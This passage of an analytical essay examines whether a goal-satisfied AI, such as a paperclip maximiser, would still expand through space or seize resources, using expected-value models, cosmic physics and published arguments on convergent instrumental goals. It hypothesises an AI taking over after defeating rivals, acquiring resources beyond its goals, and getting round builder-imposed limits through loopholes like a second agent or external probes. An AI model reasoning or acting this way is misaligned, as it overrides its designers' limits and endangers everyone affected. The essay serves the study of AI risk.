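Another argument in the reply is that the AI could not be certain that it didn't care about the rest of the universe, because even fairly simple goals are hard to evaluate. If its goal were "a million paperclips on the home planet", it would have to decide whether a clip in orbit counts, and whether the planet would still be the home planet if the star swelled and the AI moved it somewhere cooler. In his talk, Omohundro pointed out that the builders of an AI may encode its goals implicitly in a complicated algorithm, and that the AI would have reason to work out what they are. Until it had done so, it would have to act on a guess about its goals.

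An AI that is almost sure distant matter is worthless to it could still have reason to expand. Suppose it has 99% credence that the matter is worthless and 1% credence that it has value *V*. If expansion uses resources worth *C*, it is worthwhile in expectation whenever 0.01*V* exceeds *C*. If *V* is a billion clips and *C* is a thousand, the matter's expected value is ten million clips. The AI would expand even if its credence that the matter has value were only slightly above one in a million.

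The argument still holds if utility has a ceiling, although the ceiling limits *V*. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, and the AI already scores 1 if distant matter is worthless but only 0.4 if it counts. Expansion can then add at most 0.6, and if the AI gives a 1% chance that distant matter counts, the expected gain is at most 0.006. The AI would still expand unless doing so carried more than about a 0.6% risk of losing its clips.

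But doubt can also be a reason not to expand. The AI may be as unable to rule out that it ought to leave distant matter alone as it is to rule out that it ought to use it. Suppose it gives each possibility a credence of 1%, and that it would lose *V* by disturbing matter it ought to have left alone.

| What the goal turns out to mean | Credence | Result of staying | Result of expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
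| Distant matter is worthless | 98% | 0 | −*C* |
| Distant matter has value *V* | 1% | 0 | *V* − *C* |
| Distant matter ought to be left alone | 1% | 0 | −*V* − *C* |
| **Expected result** | | **0** | **−*C*** |

The two doubts cancel out, and expansion would still use up a thousand clips, so the AI stays. But if its credence that it ought to leave distant matter alone were 0.9% instead of 1%, expansion would again use up a thousand clips for an expected gain of a million. With these numbers, the AI stays only if its credence in leaving the matter alone is no more than 0.0001 percentage points below its credence in using it. An AI that makes paperclips may find it more natural to suspect that it ought to want clips elsewhere than that it ought to protect a wilderness, though an AI whose designers taught it to leave other beings alone might lean the other way.

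The reply can be defended against this because it calls only for the universe to be "under control, ready to be optimized", and the AI can control matter without using it. If it later learns that the matter is valuable, it can start using it, and if it learns that it ought to leave the matter alone, it can withdraw. If holding distant matter does a millionth of the harm that using it would do, the expected harm falls from 0.01*V* to 0.00000001*V*, and expansion is worth almost as much as it was before the second doubt was considered. This works only if the possible objection is to using the matter. Self-replicating probes must consume some material wherever they go, and if their mere presence counts as the full harm, holding the matter is no better than using it.

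Staying at home also keeps the AI's options open, because it can still launch probes later but may never be able to recall probes that are already spreading. If a billionth of the reachable universe moved out of range each year, the AI would lose about a millionth of it by thinking for a thousand years. That is a small loss if the AI can settle what it values in that time. If it still has enough doubt to justify expansion at the end, it has only postponed its departure.

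### A discovery in physics

The reply's last argument is that a discovery in fundamental physics might change what the AI's values mean. Bostrom notes that an agent whose picture of the world changes may have to translate its goal into the new terms. For example, many eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. An AI built then to keep a fixed quantity of caloric in a vault would eventually have learned that there was no such fluid. It might then have decided to store heat energy instead, but its original goal would not have specified that substitution.

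The new goal in this example is as local as the old one. Distant matter would become important only if physicists discovered something more specific, for instance that the state of the home planet depends on it. The AI can't rule that out, but it also can't rule out the opposite discovery, that tampering with distant matter would damage the planet. Its doubts about future physics can therefore cancel out in the same way as its doubts about its values.

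According to the reply, the AI would do better to take control of the universe before such a discovery than after it. Probes sent after the discovery would need about a million years to cross the galaxy, even at 10% of the speed of light. Having them in place already would save that time, which matters if somebody else might arrive first or if the newly discovered value declines with delay. A patient AI alone in its galaxy would lose little by waiting.

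The AI might also want distant matter for the experiments themselves, as the reply suggests, since some could need more energy or larger instruments than one planet can provide. This is a better reason to leave early, because the AI might never make the discovery without the experiments. But an experiment is useful only if a possible result would change what the AI does, and an AI that already has everything it wants has few decisions left to change.

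Even if all three arguments succeed, a single large drawback to expanding could be enough to keep the AI at home. If each colony had a 1% chance of becoming a rival that destroyed the clips, a satisfied AI could want more computers, doubt its values and expect surprises in physics, and still decide not to found any colonies.

### Limits built into the goal

Another participant answered that an AI could want to leave nature untouched, which is one of several limits a utility function can contain. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives two more examples, an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. Expansion or extra computing power would itself be a loss for such an AI, and slightly better planning would not make up for it.

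The participant added that anyone who assumes an immutable utility function might as well assume immutable constraints too. This correctly answers the claim that the AI could not possibly stop. The AI would still doubt what its goal means, because fixing the words "never leave the home planet" doesn't settle where the planet ends. But such a constraint gives the AI a strong reason to suspect that it ought to stay, which is what it would take for the sum above to favour staying.

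A carelessly written constraint may leave a loophole. In his talk, Omohundro imagined an AI whose builders had given it a revulsion against changing its own code. He expected it to treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to run the changed code. Similarly, an AI forbidden to leave its planet could send out a probe that does not count as part of itself. A penalty for every tonne of material that leaves the planet because of the AI's actions would close this loophole.

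### How strong the reason is

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model that shows how little it takes for an agent to seize resources it doesn't value. They divide the universe into regions. The agent chooses an action in each region, some actions require resources, and some produce them. Its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states:

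*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if the region contributes the same amount to its utility whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that preserves the resources it uses and yields new ones. Their everyday example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Suppose the agent has a plan that takes nothing from a region it is indifferent to. If a cheap lunch there uses only resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle, the agent can add it without lowering its utility.

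According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, extra resources have positive value only if the best strategy the agent could hope for includes an action that requires them. An AI that cannot satisfy its goals any further has no such action, so taking the region neither helps nor hurts, and the model does not specify which of several equally good strategies the agent will choose. Even a slight use for the resources would make taking them the better choice. Bostrom's arguments and those in the 2013 reply provide such uses, which give the AI a weak reason to expand and no reason not to, unless expansion has a drawback or the goal forbids it.

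The model leaves out one of the most likely dangers of expansion, that a colony could return and attack the home planet, because its regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that treating regions as independent is not entirely realistic.

If expansion brings a net gain, the fact that the gain is small won't protect anyone. Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault would not hand over $77 just because he could spare it. The comparison only fits an AI that has some use for the light, since an AI with no use for it would lose nothing by leaving it alone.

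An AI would also have to be a very strict maximiser to act on so small a gain. *AI prediction case study 5*, a post based on a paper by Kaj Sotala, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and a co-author, calls it nearly certain that AIs could develop Omohundro's drives. It says that the stronger claim, that they very probably would, needs extra assumptions, including that an AI would turn itself into a maximiser. Omohundro expected this because others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, for instance by selling it a series of trades that each leave it poorer. But this pressure is strongest when there are others around to exploit the agent, and an AI that has defeated every rival faces none on its own planet. If it was still only roughly rational when it won, it might never act on a gain of one in a billion. However, the war before its victory is the kind of competition that would have pushed it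 towards strict maximising.

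## The case for limited expansion

An AI could also expand for a while and then stop. If it wants to keep its million paperclips for as long as possible, it has reason to deal with anything that might destroy them, including dangers from beyond the planet. It would then take only as much territory as it needs to protect the planet. How much it needs depends on which dangers it expects and on how much danger the expansion itself creates.

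### What threatens a satisfied planet

An asteroid about ten kilometres wide struck Earth 66 million years ago and wiped out all the dinosaurs except birds. Astronomers expect an impact of that size roughly once every hundred million years, so an AI that plans for five billion years should expect about fifty. A small push can prevent an impact if the push comes early enough. Changing an asteroid's speed by two centimetres per second puts it about 6,300 kilometres off course ten years later, roughly the Earth's radius. In 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. An AI would need telescopes and a small fleet of such spacecraft, all within its own planetary system.

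The planet's star is a slower danger. The Sun brightens by about 10% every billion years, and Earth will probably lose its oceans within one to two billion years. In about five billion years, the Sun will use up the hydrogen in its core and begin to swell into a red giant. By a common estimate, it will swallow Earth roughly 7.6 billion years from now. An AI whose goal is to tend trees would have to act within about a billion years, while one whose goal is to keep steel clips in a dry vault could wait much longer.

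Either AI could put a sunshade between the planet and the star, usually proposed for a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, four times as far as the Moon. It could also move the planet outward. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so when the Sun is 10% brighter, an orbit 5% wider gives the planet the light it had before. At its peak as a red giant, the Sun will be more than 2,000 times as bright as it is today, and the planet would have to be about 45 times as far out, well beyond Neptune. The Sun will then fade. An AI that still needed energy could fuse hydrogen from Jupiter, or take its planet to a red dwarf, a small type of star that can shine for trillions of years. So to survive the ageing of its star, the AI needs its own planetary system and at most one other.

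A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could damage a whole planetary system at once. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) wrote that this risk made it rational for a civilisation to spread across its galaxy. A civilisation survives if part of it does, but if an AI's goal is to preserve paperclips on its home planet, copies of the AI around other stars wouldn't protect them. The copies could only return and make new paperclips, which helps if the AI's goal counts replacements. Burying the original paperclips under more rock might protect them better.

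The AI wouldn't need many copies of itself to survive. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that a system can have a nonzero chance of surviving forever if its number of backups grows in proportion to the logarithm of time. Suppose that each copy has a 10% chance of failing in any century, that failures are independent, and that the survivors replace any lost copies at the end of the century. The AI starts with three copies, adds two after a thousand years, two more after ten thousand, and so on with each tenfold increase in its age. The chance that it ever loses every copy is about 1%, and after ten billion years it has only 19 copies. Strictly speaking, it never stops expanding, but it leaves almost everything untouched.

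Expanding civilisations from elsewhere are a harder problem, because they can respond to what the AI does. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, the economist Robin Hanson expects humanity's descendants, if there are any, to meet aggressively expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. These aliens could come from other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies, and probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light could have reached us from 388 million.

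The AI might have little warning of an approaching probe. If a probe leaves a star 1,000 light-years away at half the speed of light, the light from its launch arrives 1,000 years before it does. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to ten years. A sentry post along the route wouldn't lengthen the warning, because its message would travel no faster than the light from the launch. The post could help only by detecting something too faint to see from home or by intercepting the probe.

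Sandberg and colleagues think the defender has an advantage because it can keep far more weaponry at home than an attacker can carry between stars. But a civilisation that surrounds a small neighbour can call in forces from further and further away, so the number arriving grows with the square of time. Even then, the attacker may lose more than it would gain from the neighbour's territory, and may do better to leave the neighbour alone. A single well-armed planet might therefore survive. If an enemy would attack regardless of its losses, however, the AI would need about as much territory as the enemy, and expanding to a fixed distance and then stopping would not be enough.

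### Colonies as rivals

The AI could send orders to a colony 1,000 light-years away, but it couldn't supervise the colony. If the colony rebelled, the AI would learn of it 1,000 years later, and any force it sent would need at least another 1,000 years to arrive.

Hanson argues that a central power might forbid colonies because they could escape its control. He expects humanity to have a strong world government within a few centuries, which would manage population, economic competition and changes in people's values. An independent colony could drop these policies, and its industries could then outcompete those at home. Colonists light-years away couldn't take an equal part in government without slowing it down dramatically. A single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo every success elsewhere, and an escape becomes more likely as colonies multiply and move further apart. A government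 that cared enough about its policies might ban colonies beyond some manageable distance, even though the ban would leave it badly outmatched if it ever met an expanding civilisation. Hanson thinks this danger, perhaps a billion years away, may not weigh much against more immediate concerns.

Part of this argument is political. Rulers fear losing status to independent colonies. An AI may not care about status, but it would care if its colonies came to want something else, since a colony that wanted the home planet's metal could take the clips. Armstrong and Sandberg think such drift would be limited, because probes could fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star. In the extreme case, every colony would be at most two steps from the first planet, leaving few generations in which values could change. But values can also change within a single colony over billions of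 years.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers sending a superintelligent overseer with each probe. The overseer wouldn't have to wait for instructions, but the AI at home would have to trust the overseer for as long as it would otherwise have to trust the colony. If the AI can build an overseer that stays loyal for a billion years, it can probably build a loyal colony too.

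Each new colony could also add to the risk of a disaster that destroys all the others. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay as possible ways to destroy a whole galactic civilisation. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If each of 100,000 independent colonies had a one in a billion chance per year of setting off such a disaster, the combined chance would be about one in ten thousand per year, and a disaster would probably happen within tens of thousands of years. A single planet with the same risk would last a billion years on average before setting one off.

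A commenter on the same post replied that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would eventually be unable to reach each other, so some would always survive. That may reassure a civilisation that wants descendants somewhere, but not an AI that cares only about its home planet, because every additional colony is another possible source of disaster.

Forbidding colonies can itself require expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a dominant group that wants to stop others from escaping does best to arrive everywhere first with "police probes" that use nothing and only prevent unauthorised activity. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) likewise expect competing groups either to flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or to expand in large numbers and claim as much as they can. The lone AI in the scenario has no subgroups to police, but its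 defeated rivals may have launched copies of themselves during the war. If one left ten years ago at 99% of the speed of light, a pursuer at 99.9% would take about 1,100 years to catch it, and would need to know its direction.

### What the probes would cost

The danger of rival colonies would matter less if interstellar probes took a lot of resources to build and launch, since the AI would then have little reason to consider them. Armstrong and Sandberg try to show that they take few. They assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever happens in nature, and that machines can automate any task people can perform. An acorn weighing a gram can grow into an oak that makes more acorns, so they suppose that a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Their upper limit for the machine's mass is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design.

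The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that machines would build from Mercury. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the power to mine material and launch it into orbit as new collectors. The new collectors would beam energy back to power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors use a third of the sunlight they catch, that a tenth of the resulting energy goes into lifting material, that half the planet is suitable for making collectors, and that each batch takes five years to process and place. Under these assumptions, growth is exponential and Mercury is gone after 31 years, most of it mined in the last four.

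Electromagnetic launchers with an efficiency of 50% would then fire the probes straight at other galaxies. A probe doesn't need fuel to speed up, but it has to carry a rocket to slow down. The type of rocket determines how fast it can travel and how much it weighs:

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
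| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times assume that the whole swarm works on nothing else, and they include launching spare probes, two per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest. With the 500-tonne machine, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

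Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. The number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with the density of such grains. They estimate that the most distant galaxies would require about 31 probes each, but if dangerous grains were ten times as common, the same formula would give about 700 trillion. They accept that reaching beyond our local group of galaxies would then be problematic. A satisfied AI that wanted only a few outposts around nearby stars could send slower probes, which dust would hardly affect.

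Such an AI wouldn't need a Dyson swarm either. With all the sunlight falling on Earth and the same efficiencies, it could launch a 35-tonne probe about every five hours. The material needed would therefore stop almost no AI from expanding, so if one stays close to home, the reason must be the danger its colonies would pose.

The speed of this construction also makes colonies more dangerous. A colony that turned against its maker could dismantle a planet in about 31 years. If it were more than 16 light-years away, it would finish before any force from home could arrive, even one sent as soon as the news reached home. An AI that wanted to be able to stop a rebellion in time would have to keep its colonies within that distance, and only a few dozen stars are that close to the Sun.

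Cosmic expansion puts more galaxies out of reach every year, which gives an AI that might want them a reason to hurry. An AI content with its planet loses only the option of using them later. It also gains some protection, because nobody in a galaxy that has moved out of reach can attack it. According to Sandberg and colleagues, gravity will hold groups and clusters of galaxies together, but in about 100 to 120 billion years each will be cut off from all the others. After that, any attacker must come from within the AI's own group or cluster.

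### Waiting for a colder universe

An AI that wants as much computation as possible might also stop expanding for a very long time if computation takes less energy later. This is the idea behind Sandberg and colleagues' aestivation hypothesis, named after the dormancy of some animals during hot summers. On this view, an early civilisation expands quickly to collect raw materials and then lies dormant until the universe has cooled.

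The reasoning starts from Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number that relates temperature to energy. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its steps in a way it can reverse, but it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors or clears memory. The cheapest place to put the resulting heat is the coldest thing available, which in the long run is the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. A refrigerator wouldn't help, because running it would use up at least as much energy as it saved.

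The cosmic background radiation is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and at that temperature one joule is enough to erase roughly 3.5 × 10^22 bits. The radiation cools as the universe expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10^−30 degrees. One joule will then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits. Because the temperature stops falling at that point, the civilisation has no reason to postpone its computing forever.

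Waiting could even replace expansion as a way to get more computation. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the energy in the Earth's mass could eventually power more computation than burning the whole observable universe could today. They note that "stay at home" civilisations with bounded utility functions might be common for this reason. They also call waiting risky, since an expanding civilisation might arrive in the meantime. A dormant civilisation would need machines to guard what it had claimed, and those machines might stop others from launching self-replicating probes.

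How far the civilisation should expand before it goes dormant depends on whether its parts need to stay in touch. A message takes 326 million years to cross a large supercluster of galaxies, and anything beyond the home cluster will eventually be permanently out of contact. A civilisation that values shared knowledge therefore gains little from expanding further, but one that values happy minds wherever they are can keep expanding and needs to delay only its computing.

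Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physical argument for waiting. They argue that erasing information uses up negentropy, the difference between a system's maximum possible disorder and its current disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of information at any background temperature. Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power the erasures and put the disorder into the cold rock, without sending anything into space. This works as well today as in a trillion years, and it continues until both rocks reach the same temperature. The aestivation argument requires a store of energy that can do work but can't absorb disorder, whereas the universe is full of matter that can do both.

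Waiting becomes worthwhile only when the civilisation's matter has settled at one temperature and only the sky is colder. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, a civilisation whose used-up store is at 300 degrees above absolute zero can then erase about 100 times as many bits if it waits for the sky to cool from 3 degrees to 0.03. But a civilisation with spare matter can avoid the wait by building an insulated container, trapping some of the background radiation inside and using that as a new cold store. Since it can do this for as long as it can find more matter, they conclude that the cooling sky is an additional reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including matter that is otherwise useless. They admit that their model is simple, and that even the late incentive to wait may disappear in a more realistic one.

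Their reply implies that an AI that seeks more computation has reason to keep going rather than stop early. The reply is less relevant to an AI that has independently decided to take no more matter. Once such an AI had used up its own stock, it would still have a reason to wait under the same model.

An AI with only a warehouse to look after needs so little computing that neither side changes much. The tree-planting AI could use more, but if each further season of planning takes ten times the computation, having 10^30 times as much would extend its plan by only 30 seasons. The plan would also be ready more than a trillion years after the island had lost its sun.

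### Whether to move before someone worse does

A satisfied AI might decide to claim the galaxy if it expected someone more dangerous to claim it otherwise. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* discusses the kind of rival it would have to fear. He starts from the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage in a competition because they can copy whatever works for their rivals. Under this assumption, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually used them.

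Carlsmith doubts that this holds against "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for their own sake. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't, because it wants the galaxy's metal. It could also agree with its rivals not to waste resources in a race, but a locust has no reason to agree because it likes the waste. Hanson (1998) had already argued in *Burning the cosmic commons* that selection may eventually determine how colonists behave at the frontier, whatever their founders wanted.

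The speed of light limits the locust's advantage. Over a million light-years, speeding up from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light would save a probe about 9,000 years, less than 1% of the journey time. A head start of 10,000 years would be worth more. An AI that wanted to win this race would therefore do better to start early than to imitate the locust, which strengthens the argument for moving first.

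But a satisfied AI only needs to hold its own planet. It can let locusts have every other galaxy, provided they leave that planet alone. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims that space warfare favours the defender, though one reader of the talk put the chance that it does, in most respects, at perhaps 80%. If defence is easy, the AI can stay at home and arm itself, but otherwise a locust with the resources of a thousand stars might take the planet.

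Let *q* be the chance that locusts ever arrive, *a* the chance that they then defeat a planet that stands alone, *b* the chance that they defeat one with a galaxy behind it, and *r* the chance that the AI's own colonies destroy the planet. Expansion makes the planet safer only if

*q* × (*a* − *b*) > *r*.

Suppose *a* is 60% and *b* is 10%. If the chance of locusts is 5%, expansion lowers the risk from them by 2.5 percentage points, so the AI moves first only if its colonies pose a smaller risk than that. If the chance of locusts is 0.1%, the colonies must pose a risk below 0.05%.

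Armstrong and Sandberg go further and conclude that a civilisation always minimises its risk by taking the universe first. This would follow if *r* were zero. It might be close to zero for simple police probes that build only copies of themselves, but a probe clever enough to defeat a superintelligent locust might also be clever enough to develop its own plans.

Vacuum decay could weaken the case for limited expansion, since anyone who learned to cause it could destroy the planet from afar without conquering it. One reader remarked that policing might then have to extend everywhere. Preventing vacuum decay would take a guard near every possible culprit, and the guards might cause it themselves. Carlsmith worries about similar remedies for locusts, such as bans on certain values or limits on colonisation, because the control they require could itself become tyrannical. He nevertheless thinks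 that the best futures would need a good deal of it.

### Planet, star system or galaxy

The AI can stay on its planet if it wants its paperclips only for a limited time, or if it accepts a small risk of losing them. If it wants them for a million years, it has about a 1% chance of facing an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, and a star like the Sun would age too little in that time to matter much. The AI may still launch a spacecraft if it sees an asteroid coming, but it doesn't need to keep anything beyond the planet afterwards.

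A star system is the natural limit for an AI that wants its paperclips to last for billions of years and doesn't expect a serious attack. Within that limit, it can deal with asteroids and a brightening star, and it can supervise whatever it builds, since a signal from Earth reaches Neptune in about four hours. A message to another star system would take years. An AI that trusts no colony should stay within its star system even if it fears locusts, as long as its colonies would be more likely than the locusts to destroy its home planet.

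An AI would stop at the edge of its galaxy only if it feared attackers who could overwhelm one star system, trusted its probes across 100,000 light-years, and believed that nobody dangerous would come from another galaxy. Without that last belief, it would have much the same reason to claim the neighbouring galaxies as it had to claim its own, and the launches would use almost none of its resources. The edge of the group of galaxies that gravity holds together is a firmer boundary, because cosmic expansion will eventually prevent anyone outside from reaching it. But the AI would have to guard that boundary for about 100 billion years before that happens.

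## Whether doubt about success would keep the AI acquiring resources

An AI with no enemies, no failing star and no asteroid heading its way could still have a use for more resources, because it can't be certain that it has achieved its goal. The AI knows what it values, in this case a million paperclips on its planet, and doubts only whether it has them.

### The million paperclips

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a programmer tries to limit an AI by giving it a target of one million paperclips, after which it should stop. Bostrom expects this to fail because a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed to achieve its goal". Counting the paperclips again therefore has a higher expected utility than stopping. The AI would acquire more cameras, robots and computers to keep counting, and in the worst case it would turn everything within reach into equipment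 for checking the count. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion".

Doubt about success can keep the AI acquiring resources even if its utility has a ceiling. Suppose that its utility is 1 if it has at least a million clips and 0 if it has fewer, and that after its first count it assigns a one in a million chance to having miscounted and fallen short. Its expected utility is 0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0.999999. A maximiser compares actions by their expected utility, which stays below the ceiling of 1 for any action that might leave the AI short of clips.

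A second count is useful because the AI can replace any clip it finds missing. If this halves the chance of a shortage, expected utility rises to 0.9999995. No number of counts will raise it to 1. As a commenter on the LessWrong post *A Little Puzzle about Termination* pointed out, finite evidence can't turn a probability between 0 and 1 into exactly 0 or 1.

On a real computer, rounding might remove the AI's reason to keep counting. The standard 64-bit number format can't distinguish 1 − 10^−17 from 1, so an AI that stored its confidence this way would eventually calculate the same expected utility for counting again as for halting. But it could avoid the problem by storing the probability that it is wrong, since the same format can represent 10^−17.

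Another commenter objected that a program checks only what its code makes it check. For example, a script that finds a number's prime factors prints them and ends without checking them. That is true of scripts, but Bostrom's argument concerns a maximiser, which compares all the actions available to it, and counting again is always one of them.

### When another check stops being worthwhile

Bostrom had already made the argument in 2012, using the example of an AI that wants 32 paperclips. He wrote that the AI could keep acquiring resources without limit if doing so had "no relevant cost". A small model shows how much the argument depends on this condition.

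Let *ε* be the chance that the AI has failed without noticing. Suppose that *R* units of resources, which it uses for checks and repairs, reduce this chance to *ε*·e^(−*kR*), where *k* measures how effective each unit is. With *k* = 1, each unit removes about 63% of the doubt that is left. Let *c* be the cost of one unit, measured on the same scale as the AI's utility. The AI then chooses *R* to make its total expected loss as small as possible:

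*ε*·e^(−*kR*) + *cR*

At any point, acquiring slightly more reduces the doubt at a rate of *kε*·e^(−*kR*) per unit and costs *c* per unit. The AI stops when the two are equal, which gives

*R* = (1/*k*) · ln(*kε*/*c*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *kε* is no greater than *c*, even the first unit costs more than it gains, and the AI acquires nothing. With an initial doubt of one in a million and *k* = 1, the results are:

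| Cost per unit (*c*) | Units acquired (*R*) | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−5 | none | 10^−6 |
| 10^−9 | about 6.9 | 10^−9 |
| 10^−12 | about 13.8 | 10^−12 |
| 0 | no stopping point | falls towards zero forever |

If the downside of acquiring each unit of resources is a thousand times smaller, the AI acquires only about seven more units. If there is no downside, the AI never stops. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds when the downside is exactly zero, but even a very small downside overturns it.

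Seven units may be a lot or a little, depending on the size of a unit. Suppose a unit is a hundredth of the home planet. Using the whole planet would then reduce the AI's doubt from 10^−6 to about 4 × 10^−50, roughly the chance of calling 164 coin tosses in a row correctly. After that, the AI would take matter from elsewhere only if the downside of taking each unit were smaller than that number. In this model, doubt about success gives the AI a good reason to use up the home planet but very little reason to expand beyond it.

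An AI that needs at least a million good clips can easily allow for random defects by making spares, as one commenter on the puzzle expected. If 1% of the clips are randomly defective, 20,000 spares reduce the chance of a shortage to less than one in 10^1,600. An AI that wants exactly a million can't use spares and has to inspect its clips instead.

Errors that affect every check are more serious. Counting by camera and counting by weight may miss different mistakes, but if the AI's memory is corrupt, every count that relies on it could be wrong in the same way. Each further check then removes less of the doubt than it does in the model. Suppose the doubt falls only to *ε*/(1 + *R*). At a cost of 10^−9 per unit, the AI now acquires about 31 units instead of seven. Even after using its whole planet, it would take matter from elsewhere at any cost below about 10^−10 per unit. That threshold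 is tiny but far larger than 4 × 10^−50, so the AI's restraint depends heavily on how well its checks work.

Extra cameras may not reduce some doubts. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence may assign a significant probability to living in a computer simulation. If it is in one, every extra camera will still show the simulated clips. This doubt lowers the AI's expected utility by the same amount whatever *R* is, so it gives the AI no reason to build another camera.

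### Where the cost comes from

A satisfied AI has no other use for its spare metal, so it isn't obvious what it would lose by using more of it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might well fail. Greater certainty about the clips would likewise be useful, but whether the AI should pursue it depends on what it would give up or put at risk.

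Some people have told Gallow that these costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the AI's desires. If the AI wants only paperclips, metal and energy cost it nothing in themselves, so *c* is just how much each unit adds to the risk to the clips.

Before the AI has defeated its rivals, that risk is high. A takeover with a 99.9% chance of success has a 0.1% chance of ending in disaster, which is a thousand times the doubt it might remove. So doubt about the count would rarely give the AI enough reason to start the war in the 2013 scenario. A more intelligent AI could plan a safer takeover, but it would also count more reliably. If the danger and the initial doubt fell by the same factor, *R* would stay the same.

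Other goals can also give an agent a reason to stop checking. People don't recount their paperclips forever, partly because they have better things to do. But suppose an AI's only goal is to have three paintings by Vermeer, and it has them. It can't be sure they are genuine, since the forger Han van Meegeren fooled leading experts in the 1930s. It also has no other use for the computers it would use to examine them. If it also wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, it would have another use for the computers, but that goal would itself be a reason to expand.

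The goals that restrain checking without encouraging expansion are those that extra resources would harm, such as leaving a wilderness alone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes an exception for final goals that penalise strategies with excessively wide-ranging effects. In the model, such a penalty makes *c* positive by design, and if the penalty is at least *kε* per unit, the AI acquires no resources for checking.

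### Milk and deadlines

Gallow also describes an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its own mind, hoarding resources or taking the customer apart for atoms would delay the delivery. He uses the example to show that some goals give an AI no reason to do these things, and accepts that it doesn't show how common such goals are.

The example covers only what the AI does before it delivers the milk. Afterwards, the AI might turn the Earth into computers to check that the bottle held a quart, that the liquid was milk and that it left the bottle at the right door. If it found a mistake, it could deliver another bottle, since a late delivery would be better than none.

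This objection is more serious the more slowly the milk loses value when it is late. Suppose the value halves every hour. A replacement that arrives a day late is then worth about one seventeen-millionth of a prompt delivery. If the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that it failed, checking after a day can gain it at most 6 × 10^−14 of the value of a prompt delivery, and checking after a week less than 10^−56. Converting the Earth would take longer than fetching another bottle and would have to be almost perfectly safe to be worthwhile. But the gain never reaches zero, so an AI that could check without losing anything would keep checking.

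Unlike a limit on the amount alone, a fixed deadline removes the AI's reason to keep checking once the time is up. If the AI's goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, a replacement is worthless after that. The AI may still be able to check, but it can't improve the result. The same is true of an AI that has to make a million paperclips by midnight.

This requires the AI to care about delivering the milk and not about its own confidence that it has. If its designers measured success every day by the probability it assigns to having delivered the milk, it would have reason to keep raising that probability. A commenter on the termination puzzle warned that writing such a probability into the utility function would make the AI vulnerable to wireheading.

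The AI could also doubt whether the deadline has passed. If it sees a one in a billion chance that its clock is fast and it still has time to correct a mistake, and a one in a million chance that it made one, checking raises its chance of success by at most 10^−9 × 10^−6 = 10^−15. Almost any danger would outweigh that gain. The doubt shrinks as time passes, even if the AI does nothing, because a clock is much less likely to be wrong by a thousand years than by a second, unless everything the AI perceives is false.

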